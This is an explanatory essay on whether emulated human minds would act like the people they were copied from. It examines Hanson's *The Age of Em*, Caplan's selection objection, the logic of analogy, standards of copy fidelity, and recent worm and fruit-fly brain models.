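# Whether Emulated Human Minds Would Behave Like the Humans They Were Copied From

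## What an emulated mind is and how its behaviour is forecast

An emulated mind, or "em", is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to respond to what it sees and hears roughly as that brain would. Nobody has built one. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, forecast in detail how a society of ems would work and live, basing much of the forecast on what researchers know about humans. His colleague Bryan Caplan objects that firms would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group of people, so nobody can infer how ems would behave from how ordinary humans do.

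Caplan and Hanson disagree about how ems would behave if they existed. Caplan (2016) allows a 1% chance that ems will emerge within a century, while Hanson, in *Introduction*, the opening chapters of the book, guesses that they will arrive within roughly that time. Hanson also expected ems to arrive before human-level artificial intelligence. The argument about their behaviour does not depend on these predictions about their arrival.

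### Originals, clans, spurs and tweaks

Hanson defines an em as software made by copying a particular human brain. Engineers scan the brain to record the features of its cells and the connections between them, then write a program in which simulated cells, connected in the same way, pass signals to one another as the real ones did. If the model is good enough, it has "close to the same overall input-output signal behavior as the original human", and one could talk with it and persuade it to do useful work. The makers would need fast, cheap computers, very fine scans, and a model of how each type of brain cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out. They would not need to know how the brain thinks. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compares the job to porting software, because a programmer who knows a program's language can move it to a new machine without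 understanding what the program does.

The definition doesn't settle whether an em feels anything, and Caplan doubts that it would. But Hanson pointed out in the 1994 essay that a model that responds as the brain did has to act as if it feels. We can therefore forecast an em's behaviour without knowing whether it feels anything.

In the essay's example, the original is a contract lawyer whose brain is scanned. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so the lawyer would not live on as a human. The em wakes up remembering her clients and the moment before the scan. Hanson said in a talk, also called *The Age of Em*, that someone would have to convince it that it is now the emulation.

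Next, somebody offers to pay for a copy of this em. Hanson supposes that the original keeps whatever the two cannot share, such as her spouse and her job, while the copy has the same memories and skills but starts without them. The lawyer might agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether a contract lawyer's wages, plus interest on any starting wealth, would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, she might agree even though the copy starts out in debt for her own hardware. Many ems would refuse such offers, but a few who accept are enough to drive wages down. They keep making copies until the wage falls close to the lowest that any one of them will work for, and by then a large fraction of all contract lawyers are copies of one person.

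A clan is all the ems descended from one original human. In the book, Hanson expects the thousand most productive clans to earn most of the wages.

Suppose one of the lawyer's copies has six leases to check by evening. She can split off six more copies, each of whom reads one lease, reports on it, and then ends or retires to a much slower and cheaper speed. Hanson calls such a short-lived copy a spur. He reckons that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, though whatever they would have learned from the task is lost, and he expects most ems at any one time to be spurs. In his account, the lawyer thinks of a spur's end as choosing not to remember an afternoon, rather than as her death.

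A tweak is a deliberate change to an em's software that alters how the mind works. An employer might want the lawyer to be less interested in art or in having children, and Hanson thinks tweaks that weaken such inclinations are the most likely. He assumes that nobody could usefully reorganise an em beyond a limited set of tweaks, since brains are complex and poorly understood. This assumption matters because if employers could rebuild the lawyer's mind at will, knowing the lawyer would be little help in predicting how her clan would behave.

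Ems can also run at different speeds, at a cost roughly proportional to speed. Hanson's typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human, so the era he describes might last only a year or two on the calendar but feel like several millennia to the ems living in it.

### Applying standard theory to copies

Hanson assumes that ems are cheap to make, then repeatedly applies widely accepted science to work out what follows. He starts with physics and electrical engineering, goes on to economics and business, and finishes with sociology and psychology. Where theory leaves something open, he picks the most likely or simplest value. For example, he usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He calls the results "educated and often weak guesses". In *My Questions For Bryan*, he asks critics to set aside how likely they find the scenario and judge whether each forecast follows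 from standard theory, given the premises.

According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2016), Hanson does this by making a sweeping general statement, citing a source that turns out to support it, and then drawing every corollary he can from the statement.

Some of the forecasts depend very little on psychology. If factories can turn out workers as fast as they turn out machines, wages fall towards the cost of the hardware, more or less whoever the workers are. Hanson lists several forecasts that he thinks hold for any plausible mix of em personalities, including low wages, fast growth, cheap training (train a few, copy them many times) and the frequent use of spurs, which are copies that soon end. Spurs are a doubtful entry on that list because they depend on temperament. Hanson himself describes the ems of the top clans as comfortable with splitting off spurs, and an em who dreaded it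 would be a poor source of them, though competition would tend to select ems with the right temperament.

Other forecasts openly rely on human precedent. In *Rules*, a chapter of the book, Hanson argues that law will almost certainly continue among ems because it serves important functions in most farming and industrial societies. He reasons similarly about work, love and loyalty, though with progressively less human evidence.

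Hanson expects ems to work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day (a day as the em experiences it), partly because wages near subsistence leave little room for leisure and partly because people have worked similar hours before. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he cites the years from about 1820 to 1850, when men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week. Twelve-hour days come to 72 hours over a six-day week, which is within that range, though a seven-day week would exceed it.

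Ems reproduce by copying and don't need sex, but Hanson expects the demand for sex and romantic pair-bonds to persist because he thinks ems are unlikely to lose any large part of human psychology. He also argues that productive people tend to be married and an em economy would favour productive people, so ems would tend to be married as well. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the lawyer's copy in the 1994 example starts out without the lawyer's spouse and so inherits at most an inclination to marry. Hanson then suggests arrangements that have no human precedent. If employers want more women than men, the men might run slowly and speed up now and then to meet their faster partners. Older copies of a couple might also arrange the match for younger ones.

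Hanson predicts that ems will trust their clans more than people now trust their families or identical twins. Much of his forecast depends on this trust, including his claims that clans will raise money together, take legal responsibility for their members and negotiate over labour as a bloc. The prediction goes beyond the human data, since the closest human case is identical twins, who are not very similar to a clan of a million. Hanson was less sure in 1994, when he wrote that some families of copies might be very loyal while others might fight constantly. He also noted that identical twins who live together differ more from each other than twins reared apart, and concluded that an em with a million copies would try even harder to be different.

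### The scenario from 1994 to the present

Hanson's "If Uploads Come First", dated 8 March 1994, appeared in the magazine *Extropy*. "Upload" was his word for what he later called an em. He asked what would happen if designing an intelligent machine from scratch proved so hard that people learned to copy brains first.

Hanson's 1994 essay already contains both sides of the later quarrel. He thought people would stay much the same on the inside, with familiar motives and abilities, because the brain would be poorly understood. But he also expected copying to set off a rapid evolution of values, in which ems descended from a few people with extreme values, willing to work for the lowest wages, would soon dominate. Investors would speed this up by lending to capable candidates with the most "extreme and pliable values". "Pliable" is close to what Caplan would say 22 years later. Hanson thought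 ordinary human values were varied and flexible enough to meet the demand, so nobody would need to reshape ems by torture or the software equivalent of drugs.

*The Age of EM* came out in hardback on 1 June 2016. A revised paperback with four new sections and 18% more text followed in June 2018, and Hanson was still presenting the book in 2026, at a meeting in Puerto Rico.

### The dispute with Caplan

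Caplan's review appeared about a week after the hardback. Caplan (2016) granted the technology for the sake of argument and made ten criticisms, of which the sixth is the one that matters for ems' behaviour. He noted that Hanson argues by analogy from what humans typically do in a situation to what ems will typically do in it, because ems are copies of humans. But Hanson also repeatedly says that only a tiny sample of humans would be copied. Caplan asked why employers would not choose the most "robot-like" people available, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". If they did, most of the book's detail would be roughly the opposite of what would happen. A few days later Caplan (2016) called talk of ems' love lives and religiosity "silly".

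Besides sharing the technological premise, the two economists agree, according to Hanson's *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, that a competitive em economy would seek out whichever people, tweaks and training methods produce the most. They disagree about what the resulting workers would be like. Hanson looks at the most productive people alive and compares ems to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic medallists, who have plenty of personality. Caplan expects ems to be obedient, because humans would at first decide which brains to copy, and owners profit more from workers who obey without threats. Hanson therefore pictures a lawyer who loves her job and bargains over the terms of each copy, while Caplan pictures one who does as she is told and has nothing to bargain over. Most of what Hanson writes about friendship, marriage and politics among ems fits only the lawyer he pictures.

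Hanson replied within days that past humans also differed from people today in how long they worked and how far they submitted to their bosses, yet analogy with people today still helps us understand them. He then asked Caplan to rate the book's forecasts against what tenured social scientists would have produced on the same task. On 16 June Caplan (2016) ranked Hanson at the 20th percentile for accuracy and at the 99th or above for the number of forecasts. Caplan wrote that "the entire analysis hinges on which people get emulated" and that at least 90% of the details would be wrong if employers copied robot-like people and treated the copies as slaves.

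Hanson did not see how so much could depend on personality, and challenged Caplan to check five random pages. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan took the pages from the parts on economics, organisation and sociology, commented on 23 quotations, and lowered his estimate of how much was wrong to 80%. Hanson did his own count and excluded four quotations, two because he thought Caplan had misread them, one because they disagreed only over a single word, and one because Caplan had declined to judge it. Caplan had rejected 12 of the remaining 19, or 63%. Half of those rejections came from his belief that ems would be robot-like, and without them the figure falls to 31%.

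Neither Caplan's total nor Hanson's deserves much trust, because the sample is small, Caplan picked the quotations and Hanson picked the exclusions. The gap between 63% and 31% is more useful, because it shows that about a third of the claims on these pages depend on the kind of person employers would copy. That is far less than 90%, but much more than Hanson had allowed.

In July the debate turned to slavery. Hanson, in *The Future of Slavery*, reviewed the economic literature and found no support for the idea that all ems would be slaves without human personalities. On 19 July Caplan (2016) explained his reasoning in five steps and narrowed the claim to a large majority of ems, "effectively slaves with little human personality". Hanson summarised the exchange in *Caplan Debate Status*, then tried to restate Caplan's position in terms Caplan would accept. At the end of the month Caplan (2016)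 marked two of the restatement's nine claims correct, two incorrect and the rest partly correct.

Hanson and Caplan debated that October at the Soho Forum, a debating series. The resolution was that robots will eventually dominate the world and eliminate human abilities to earn wages. Caplan (2016) was surprised that Hanson defended a very weak sense of "dominate", in which tractors already dominate farming.

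## The argument from copying, premise by premise

In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on Bet On It, his blog, Caplan sums up the reasoning behind many of Hanson's forecasts. It has three steps:

1. Humans typically do X in situation Y.
2. Ems are copies of humans.
3. So ems will typically do X in situation Y.

For example, X might be getting married and Y having a steady job. The formulation is Caplan's, but Hanson did not dispute it in his reply and defended this way of reasoning as useful.

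As it stands, the argument could have true premises and a false conclusion, because the second premise doesn't specify how good the copies are, which humans they are copied from, how they live, or what anyone does to them later.

### The missing premises

The conclusion follows if we add four more premises. Taking X to be getting married, the table shows how each of the four could fail for the contract lawyer in Hanson's 1994 essay.

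| Premise | How it could fail | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Given the same inputs, an em responds about as its original would have. | The model handles hormones badly, so the lawyer's em never falls in love. | How faithful a copy must be to act like the original |
| The em's situation is like the human one in the respects that lead humans to do X. | The em has no free time and meets nobody outside its team. | When an emulated mind's situation is similar to a human one |
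| The people employers copy do X in that situation about as often as humans in general. | Employers chose the lawyer because, unlike most people, she has no wish to marry. | The objection that a few hand-picked people are not typical humans; Whether docile or independent people would be copied |
| Nobody later changes the em in a way that affects whether it does X. | Her employer buys a tweak that dulls her interest in romance. | Changes made to emulated minds after copying |

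Any one of these failures breaks the argument, though the conclusion might still be true. Ems might marry for reasons of their own, such as firms paying couples more. The argument needs all four premises, so it is less certain than any one of them. Someone who is 90% sure of each premise, and thinks they are independent, should be only about 66% sure that all four are true.

### One em and most ems

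The table covers two inferences. The individual inference is from what one person would do to what that person's em would do. It requires a faithful copy, a similar situation and no later changes, but the original need not be typical. If the lawyer would marry, so would her em, even if no other lawyer would. The population inference is from what humans typically do to what ems typically do. It also requires that the people employers copy be typical, at least as far as X is concerned.

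Suppose that 70% of humans do X in some situation, but only 30% of the people employers copy do. Employers copy a thousand people and make a million ems of each. Every em is perfectly faithful, lives in the same situation as its original and stays as it was made. The 300 originals who do X have 300 million copies who also do X, out of a billion ems in total. The individual inference is correct for every em, but the population inference puts the share who do X at 70% when it is actually 30%. Better scans would not fix this error, because the scans are already perfect.

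The forecast's accuracy depends on the share of ems who do X, not the share of originals. If the 300 people who do X had clans of six million each, while the other clans stayed at one million, then 1.8 billion of the 2.5 billion ems, or 72%, would do X. The forecast would then be nearly right, but by luck.

We can write the same thing in symbols. For each person $i$, let $p_i$ be the chance that $i$ does X in situation Y, let $q_i$ be the chance that one of $i$'s ems does X, and let $w_i$ be the fraction of all ems that descend from $i$. The individual inference is that $q_i \approx p_i$. With $N$ humans in all, the population inference is that

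$$\sum_i w_i q_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i .$$

The right-hand side is an average that weights everyone equally. On the left, $w_i$ is zero for nearly everyone, because almost no one is copied. So even if $q_i = p_i$ for every original, the two sides match only if the people with large clans do X about as often as everyone else.

This is easy to miss in Caplan's three steps because "typically" means "in most humans" in the first step and "in most ems" in the last. The same slip is obvious in a more familiar case. Adults typically can't dunk a basketball, and professional players are adults, but it doesn't follow that professional players typically can't dunk. The slip matters less when "typically" covers almost everyone, as in "humans typically get lonely if they are cut off from all company", because employers would have to go looking for the exceptions. Marriage and religious belief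 vary much more, so even a mild preference among employers could change how common they are among ems.

Hanson makes both inferences. In an interview with Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he said that ems have "mostly the same range of desires as humans", and then that most ems will descend from a few hundred people. These statements are compatible, because a few hundred people could have most of the range of human desires, but in very different proportions from the population as a whole. In his talk on the book, Hanson called ems "psychologically humans" but "not typical humans". When he argues that ems would tend to marry because productive people do, he replaces "humans" in the first step with "highly productive humans", which improves the argument. He still needs the third premise in the table, which becomes the claim that the people employers copy would resemble the people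 who are most productive now. Caplan denies that claim.

Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, used the population inference against Hanson. On his blog, Computational Complexity (2016), he objected that Hanson expects ems to be more rational than humans often are, although ems are supposed to be human emulations. Hanson could answer that employers would select unusually rational people to copy, but if selection can make ems more rational than most of us, it can also make them more docile.

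Caplan accepts the individual inference, and his own arguments depend on it. He expects ems copied from docile people to be docile. In his July 2016 post on slavery, he also argued that employers could make a few dozen copies of a worker, see how much they achieve under pressure and hold all the other copies to that standard. This works only if one copy's behaviour is a good guide to another's. So the two economists disagree about the population inference but hardly at all about the individual one.

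### Whether this is reasoning by analogy

Hanson and Caplan both describe the forecasts as analogies between humans and ems. Hanson thinks the analogies are useful, while Caplan, on Bet On It, calls them "largely spurious". The individual inference meets philosophers' criteria for a good analogy much better than the population inference does.

An ordinary argument from analogy takes two things that are known to be alike in some ways and concludes that a further feature of one is probably shared by the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) collects examples that range from very weak to very strong. In 1785 Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes as the Earth does, and concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they had life. At the other extreme, engineers can work out the stresses in a planned structure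 by running water through pipes, because the equations for the two have the same form.

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, set out such arguments in two columns in 1966, one for each of the things compared. Here is a forecast about ems in that form:

| Workers around 1830 | Ems |
|---|---|
| Human brain | Model of a human brain |
| Wages near subsistence | Wages near subsistence |
| Long working hours | Long working hours (inferred) |

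The rows show similarities between the two cases, but Hesse cared more about how the entries within a column are connected. She required that the known features be causally related to the one we infer, so low wages must help to produce long hours among the workers of 1830. She also required that the second column not be known to lack anything essential to that causal relation. A third condition, that the two things share observable similarities, is too strict, according to the encyclopedia, because many good analogies in mathematics and physics depend on shared structure alone. An em would also fail this condition, at least if we looked inside, because a simulated brain cell looks nothing like a real one.

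Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, relaxed Hesse's conditions. He argued that a good analogy must explicitly connect the known features to the inferred one in the first case. This connection could be a cause, a statistical correlation or a mathematical proof. It must also be able to hold more generally, with no critical difference that would stop it from holding in the second case. Many similarities are not enough without such a connection. For example, the features Mars shares with the Earth are little evidence about life on Mars unless they have something to do with life.

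The individual inference passes Bartha's test easily, because engineers set out to copy the connection between a person's brain and her behaviour. We infer an em's behaviour from a mechanism that its makers have reproduced, whereas in most analogies we notice that two things look alike and hope that the same mechanism lies behind both.

In the 1980s Todd Davies and Stuart Russell described a kind of background knowledge that would make an analogy as certain as a deduction. Suppose that the value of a used car depends only on its year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. Then if two cars match on all six and one is worth $5,000, so is the other. In general, if $Q$ is some function $F$ of the factors $P_1, \ldots, P_m$, and two things agree on every factor, they must agree on $Q$, even if nobody knows how $F$ works. For an em, $Q$ is behaviour, and the factors are the structure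 and state of the brain together with the inputs that reach it. (If brains are noisy, then what must match is the probability of each response.)

The encyclopedia's objection to this approach is that we seldom know all the relevant factors. Researchers who test a drug on rats can't list every difference between rats and people that might affect the result. The makers of an em couldn't list the relevant features of a brain either, but they wouldn't have to, because they would copy every cell and connection, whether it mattered or not. They couldn't be sure, though, that they had copied the brain in enough detail.

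John Norton, another philosopher of science, thinks that no general rule justifies analogies, and that each good one depends on a particular fact about the two things being compared. Bartha (2020) agrees that no universal formal scheme exists. In one of Norton's examples, Galileo saw points of light on the moon ahead of the advancing sunlight and concluded that they were mountain tops. He was right because light and shadow work the same way there as on Earth. For an em and its original, the corresponding fact is that both process signals in the same way, because somebody built the em to do so.

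The individual inference is an analogy by the definition in *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025), which requires the same relations to hold between different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. It fits because simulated cells stand in the same relations to one another as the living cells did. But calling the inference an analogy makes it sound weaker than it is, since it is much more like expecting a program to give the same results on a second computer than like Reid's guess about the planets.

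The population inference has no such support, because nothing about copying makes the share of ems who do X equal to the share of humans who do. It is more like generalising from a sample. A pollster who interviews a thousand people can estimate what a whole country thinks if the way she picked them had nothing to do with their opinions. The argument from copying goes in the opposite direction, from humans in general to the few whom employers copy, but it depends on the same condition. If employers drew a thousand names at random and made equally many copies of each person, then in 19 draws out of 20 the share of ems doing X would be within about three percentage points of the human 70%. So the threat to the inference is that employers hand-pick the originals, not that there are few of them.

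This also limits Hanson's reply that we already use people today to understand people in the past. Archaeologists do reason this way, and the encyclopedia gives the example of odd marks on the necks of ancient Moche pots from Peru. Potters there today use such marks to tell their own pots apart when they share a kiln, so the Moche potters probably did too. Such cases support the idea that behaviour carries over between quite different circumstances, but they do little to answer the selection objection, because nobody picked the potters of ancient Peru, or the workers of 1830, from among billions of candidates.

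### "Just as human as you or me"

Caplan's first criticism of the book was that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind". Hanson says he will leave aside whether ems are conscious, but Caplan thinks he tacitly assumes an extreme version of the view that ems are "just as human as you or me". As evidence, Caplan points out that Hanson calls ems our "descendants" and writes very little about biological humans. He argues that a truly agnostic author would have divided the book evenly between the two. In a later summary on Econlib, he said biological humans got about 2% of the book.

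Hanson answered that this was a complaint about language and emphasis. He said he was applying the human sciences to ems, and that replacing "people" with a phrase like "machines that act like humans" every time would have made the book unreadable. He had written little about biological humans because he thought very little happens to them in the em era. Caplan called that explanation "bizarre", since on Hanson's own account humans become fabulously rich almost overnight. Caplan wanted to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have and what would become of their politics. He thought ignoring all this made sense only if ems are literally conscious.

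Caplan is right that there is more to say about the humans, and he may be right about where Hanson's sympathies lie, but neither point is evidence against the forecasts. Someone who thought ems were empty machines could still write a whole book about them, because they would be doing nearly all the work in the economy. To predict what an em will do, Hanson has to assume only that it acts as its original would have acted. The word "human" is still risky, because a reader who accepts that each em behaves like some human can easily start to picture an average human, and so make the population inference without noticing.

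### What ems do and what they feel

The four premises in the table concern what reaches the em, how it responds, whom employers copy and what anyone changes later. None of them mentions consciousness. As Hanson pointed out in a 1994 essay, a faithful em has to act as if it feels, whether or not it does. The lawyer would insist that she was conscious, and her em would insist the same about itself, so the em's testimony couldn't settle whether it was conscious.

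For a forecaster, the objection that a model without consciousness would behave differently from the original depends on whether the copy is faithful. If consciousness affects what people do by changing the signals that brain cells send, a model that lacked it would either send the wrong signals, which would make it a bad copy, or send the right ones anyway and behave like the original. A reader named Dan Hill, commenting on Caplan's post on slavery, asked which part of the mind the makers would have to leave out to avoid creating consciousness.

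Caplan's doubts about consciousness don't give him a reason to reject the forecasts. In *Beware Concept Intuitions*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson traces those doubts to an intuition that nothing could be both mind and matter, and that intuition implies nothing about how a machine would act. In an August 2016 post on Econlib, Caplan asked readers to suppose that AIs "perfectly simulate thoughts and feelings" while having neither. His slavery scenario depends on a similar assumption. In it, employers threaten ems with horrible pain to make them work harder, although Caplan thinks ems would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder. A reader, Jan Mikkelsen, took this scenario as a reason to think of such ems as conscious. But the scenario requires only that ems respond to threats as people do, so Caplan can keep his view of consciousness as long as he grants that ems act like people who can suffer.

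Caplan thinks consciousness matters to whether a world of ems would be good. In the August post, he wrote that if ems feel nothing, preferring trillions of them to the human race "could well be the greatest normative error ever made". But people who disagree about this can still agree about how ems will behave, such as how many hours they will work.

### How beliefs about consciousness would affect ems

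People's beliefs about whether ems are conscious matter to the forecasts, even if the truth of those beliefs does not, because they would affect how people treated ems. Caplan expects that most humans would not see ems as human, and that the law would reflect this. He argues that empathy evolved mainly to help humans cooperate with one another, so we feel only a little for other large mammals and even less for anything more distant. An em without legal or moral protection would be in a very different situation from the free workers on whom Hanson bases his forecasts.

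Hanson thinks ems would win people over. In 2017 he and Caplan discussed a ten-year-old study of which things people think have minds, in which participants rated a robot low on experience. In a passage Caplan quotes in *Em Bet?*, on Bet On It, Hanson attributed the low rating to participants' belief that the robot had little capacity for pain, desire or personality. He argued that ems would be more articulate and expressive than most humans and could soon persuade people that they have these capacities, as the robot characters in *Westworld* and *Battlestar Galactica* do. He offered Caplan a bet on it. A reader of the same post on Econlib (2017) replied that in both series people change their attitude once they learn that a character isn't human. Television drama is weak evidence for either side, and the robot in the study was nothing like an em, so nobody really knows how people would react.

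Beliefs about consciousness would also affect who became an em. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so he argues that the first people scanned must either see ems as human and expect decent treatment, or be killed against their will. If they are volunteers, hardly any of them will think that an em is an empty machine. By the individual inference, their ems will share this outlook, so most early ems will believe that ems have feelings, whatever other people think.

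This could matter a great deal if ems manage other ems. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's slavery post, pointed out that a human owner who checked on ordinary ems once a day would see them only once every three or four years of the ems' own time. Day to day, they would answer to em managers. McCluskey expected those managers to empathise with their em employees for the same reasons human managers empathise with theirs. He also wondered why an em who thought ems had no experiences would care about its own future.

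## How faithful a copy must be to act like the original

The individual inference requires a faithful copy. No copy of a brain would be perfect, so a forecaster needs to know how accurate a copy must be and which errors would change its behaviour.

### Building a brain model from its parts

In his 1994 essay, Hanson supposes that researchers can divide a brain into small units, such as cells, clusters of cells, or synapses (the junctions where cells pass signals). Each unit has limited internal states and affects other units in only a few ways. Hanson argues that if researchers have a "good enough" model of how each kind of unit changes when others act on it, the whole model will behave broadly like the brain, though not in every detail.

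Hanson thinks good enough unit models must exist, even if they are hard to find, because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local. What a unit does depends on a limited amount of information about itself and whatever touches it. He adds that brain states are stable against small disturbances, so slight errors in the units shouldn't disrupt the whole brain. This second claim is easier to doubt, because a faulty model of one type of cell is wrong in every cell of that type all the time, unlike a passing disturbance.

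Hanson warned that most models that fell just short of good enough would probably go crazy or attempt suicide, because they would get important details wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotions. So a brain might cope with many small faults scattered among its cells but still fail because of one fault in something that acts on all of them.

The writer Tim Lee pointed out a weakness in Hanson's comparison with porting software. Programmers can move a program they don't understand to a new machine because the old machine's designers specified exactly what that machine does, and therefore which of its physical details don't matter. Nobody wrote a specification for the brain, so modellers would have to guess which details to keep. Lee argued that their small mistakes would grow, as they do in long-range weather forecasts.

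Hanson replied, in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, that evolution shaped brains to process signals, whereas nothing shaped the weather to do so. A signal processor must keep a steady relation between its inputs and outputs and shield that relation from almost everything else that happens inside it. Hanson concluded that modellers can leave out most of the physical detail. Lee answered that they would then need to understand the brain after all. Hanson said they would need to understand only how each type of cell handles signals.

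As evidence, Hanson cited the 200,000 people who then had artificial ears, which work without simulating the physics of a real ear. He also noted that people can do most jobs after a knock on the head, or on moderate doses of drugs that interfere with the brain's own signals. The ears are weak evidence, because a living brain can learn to make up for faults in an artificial ear's signals, and an em would have no healthy brain to do that. The drugs are better evidence, but for the modest conclusion that the equivalent of "human brains on mild drugs" would be good enough to replace workers throughout most of the economy. That may be true, but a lawyer who has had two drinks can still read a lease while being friendlier, ruder or more reckless than usual. Hanson's forecasts about wages require only that an em can do the job, but his forecasts about marriage and loyalty also require it to want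 roughly what its original wanted.

### Three standards of likeness

Whether Lee's compounding errors matter depends on how closely the em must match its original. Suppose the contract lawyer's boss often asks her to check one more lease in the evening, and she agrees four times out of five. We could judge her em by any of three standards.

| Standard | What the em would have to do |
|---|---|
| The same moment-to-moment behaviour | Agree on exactly the evenings when the lawyer would have agreed |
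| The same probabilities of behaviour | Agree four times out of five |
| The same broad character | Be about as obliging as she was, perhaps agreeing three times out of four |

Even a perfect copy would fail the strictest standard, because brains are noisy. The tiny pores that let charged particles into a brain cell, for example, open and close partly at random. Suppose such noise gives the lawyer and her em each an 80% chance of agreeing on a given evening, independently of each other. Both agree on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of evenings and both refuse on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they do the same thing on 68%. The chance that they match on 20 evenings in a row is $0.68^{20}$, or about 1 in 2,200. If we could rewind the month and run it again, the lawyer would match her own earlier choices no more often. Two ems would behave identically if they ran the same program with the same inputs and the same list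 of random numbers, but neither would reliably match the lawyer.

Lee's comparison with the weather is a good argument against expecting an em to match its original from moment to moment, but a much weaker one against the other two standards. A model that can't predict whether it will rain on a particular day next month may still correctly predict how often it rains in April. Similarly, an em could do something different from its original within minutes and still be the same sort of person.

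Social forecasts are about how often people do things. Nobody who uses the argument from copying needs to know on which evening a particular em will work late. In the earlier notation, with $p_i$ for the original, $q_i$ for the em and $w_i$ for the clan's share of all ems, imperfect copying adds an error to the forecast of

$$\sum_i w_i\,(q_i - p_i).$$

The average error across copies can be close to zero even if many of the copies are poor, as long as some take a given action too often and others too seldom. So a forecast about a whole society needs the copies' probabilities of taking that action to be right only on average, but a forecast about one clan needs that clan's probabilities to be right.

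A copy with the same broad character is good enough for rough forecasts, such as whether most ems will have friends, but not for forecasts about rare acts. Suppose the lawyer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing from a client in any year, and a slight fault in the emulation raises her em's chance to 1 in 1,000. Her friends would notice no difference, but a clan of a million such ems would commit about 1,000 thefts a year instead of 100.

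Some people who study emulation define success in terms of a person's place in society. In MIRI's *Randal Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), the interviewer asked Koene, a researcher in the field, how detailed a model would have to be to achieve "social role-fit emulation". The interviewer chose that criterion, which comes from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, to set aside questions about consciousness.

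### One person tested twice

*Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes measuring an em's fidelity by giving it and its original the same large set of tests. These would cover memory, planning, language, motor skill and social understanding, and would include questions about events in the person's own life. The two sets of scores should match, whether high or low, so if the original was dyslexic, the em should be too.

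The scores can't match perfectly, because people have good days and bad days and don't get the same score twice. The fair ceiling is how well people's scores agree with their own scores on another occasion. Suppose a score is the sum of a lasting trait, which varies across people with variance $\sigma_T^2$, and passing noise with variance $\sigma_e^2$. If we test a group of people twice, the correlation between their first and second scores is

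$$r = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

A perfect em would have its original's trait but fresh noise, so the correlation between ems and originals would also be $r$. Suppose, for illustration, that $r$ is 0.8 and a batch of ems correlates with its originals at only 0.6. Dividing 0.6 by 0.8 gives an estimated correlation of 0.75 between the lasting traits of the ems and those of their originals. If the batch had reached 0.8, the correlation would give no evidence that the copies were imperfect.

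We would also have to compare the averages, since a change that affects everyone equally doesn't alter a correlation. If copying made every em ten points less sociable, the most sociable person would still have the most sociable em, and the correlation would stay the same.

The timing of the tests matters too. Linssen and Koene expect that leaving a biological body would change an em's personality, desires and goals. They see this as a reason to test the em straight after the upload, before these changes can be confused with faults in the copy. For an em running at a thousand times human speed, a retest one week later would compare the lawyer with someone about 19 years older. If the scan destroys her brain, the makers must finish testing her beforehand.

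Linssen and Koene regard even a comprehensive set of tests as necessary but not sufficient. One reason is that a copy might pass familiar tests and still behave unlike the original in a new situation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make one up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that there wasn't one. The distinction matters for ems because they would live in conditions that no human has faced, so nobody could check their behaviour there against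 their originals'.

### What brain models could do by 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed brain models of five animals, from the worm *C. elegans* to humans. The worm is about a millimetre long and has 300 neurons. Biologists published a map of its neural connections, known as a connectome, in 1986, but models of the worm are still far from complete.

The most advanced worm simulation in the review is BAAIWorm, from 2024. It contains detailed models of 136 of the worm's 300 neurons and a simulated body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm moves in a realistic zigzag and can follow a chemical gradient, but it lacks most of the behaviour of real worms. Its builders also measured how strongly the activity of each pair of neurons was correlated and compared the results with recordings from real worms. The mean squared error was 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to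 1. That is a modest match, particularly as the builders had tuned the connections to reproduce the recorded activity.

No worm model included neuropeptides, small molecules that carry signals between cells and often bypass the synapses, and this is a serious gap. Randi and colleagues activated individual neurons in the worm's head and watched the others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those the wiring would suggest, because some travelled outside the synapses.

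The fruit fly has produced the best result so far. In 2024 Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the review, and his colleagues modelled more than 127,000 neurons of an adult fly's brain, with over 50 million connections. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. The team adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a connection, using what was already known about feeding. They then switched on taste neurons, or neurons that sense movement of the antennae, in the model and predicted which other neurons would respond and which ones feeding and grooming depended on. Experiments agreed with 91% of 164 predictions.

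Shiu's team had only one number to adjust, which left little room to force the model to fit, so this is much better evidence than the worm's zigzag. It is hard to say how much better without knowing how many of the 164 a simple rule of thumb would have got right. The tests also covered two circuits that biologists already understood well. The model has no body, its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, and it lacks direct electrical contacts between cells. It also treats chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin as simply excitatory.

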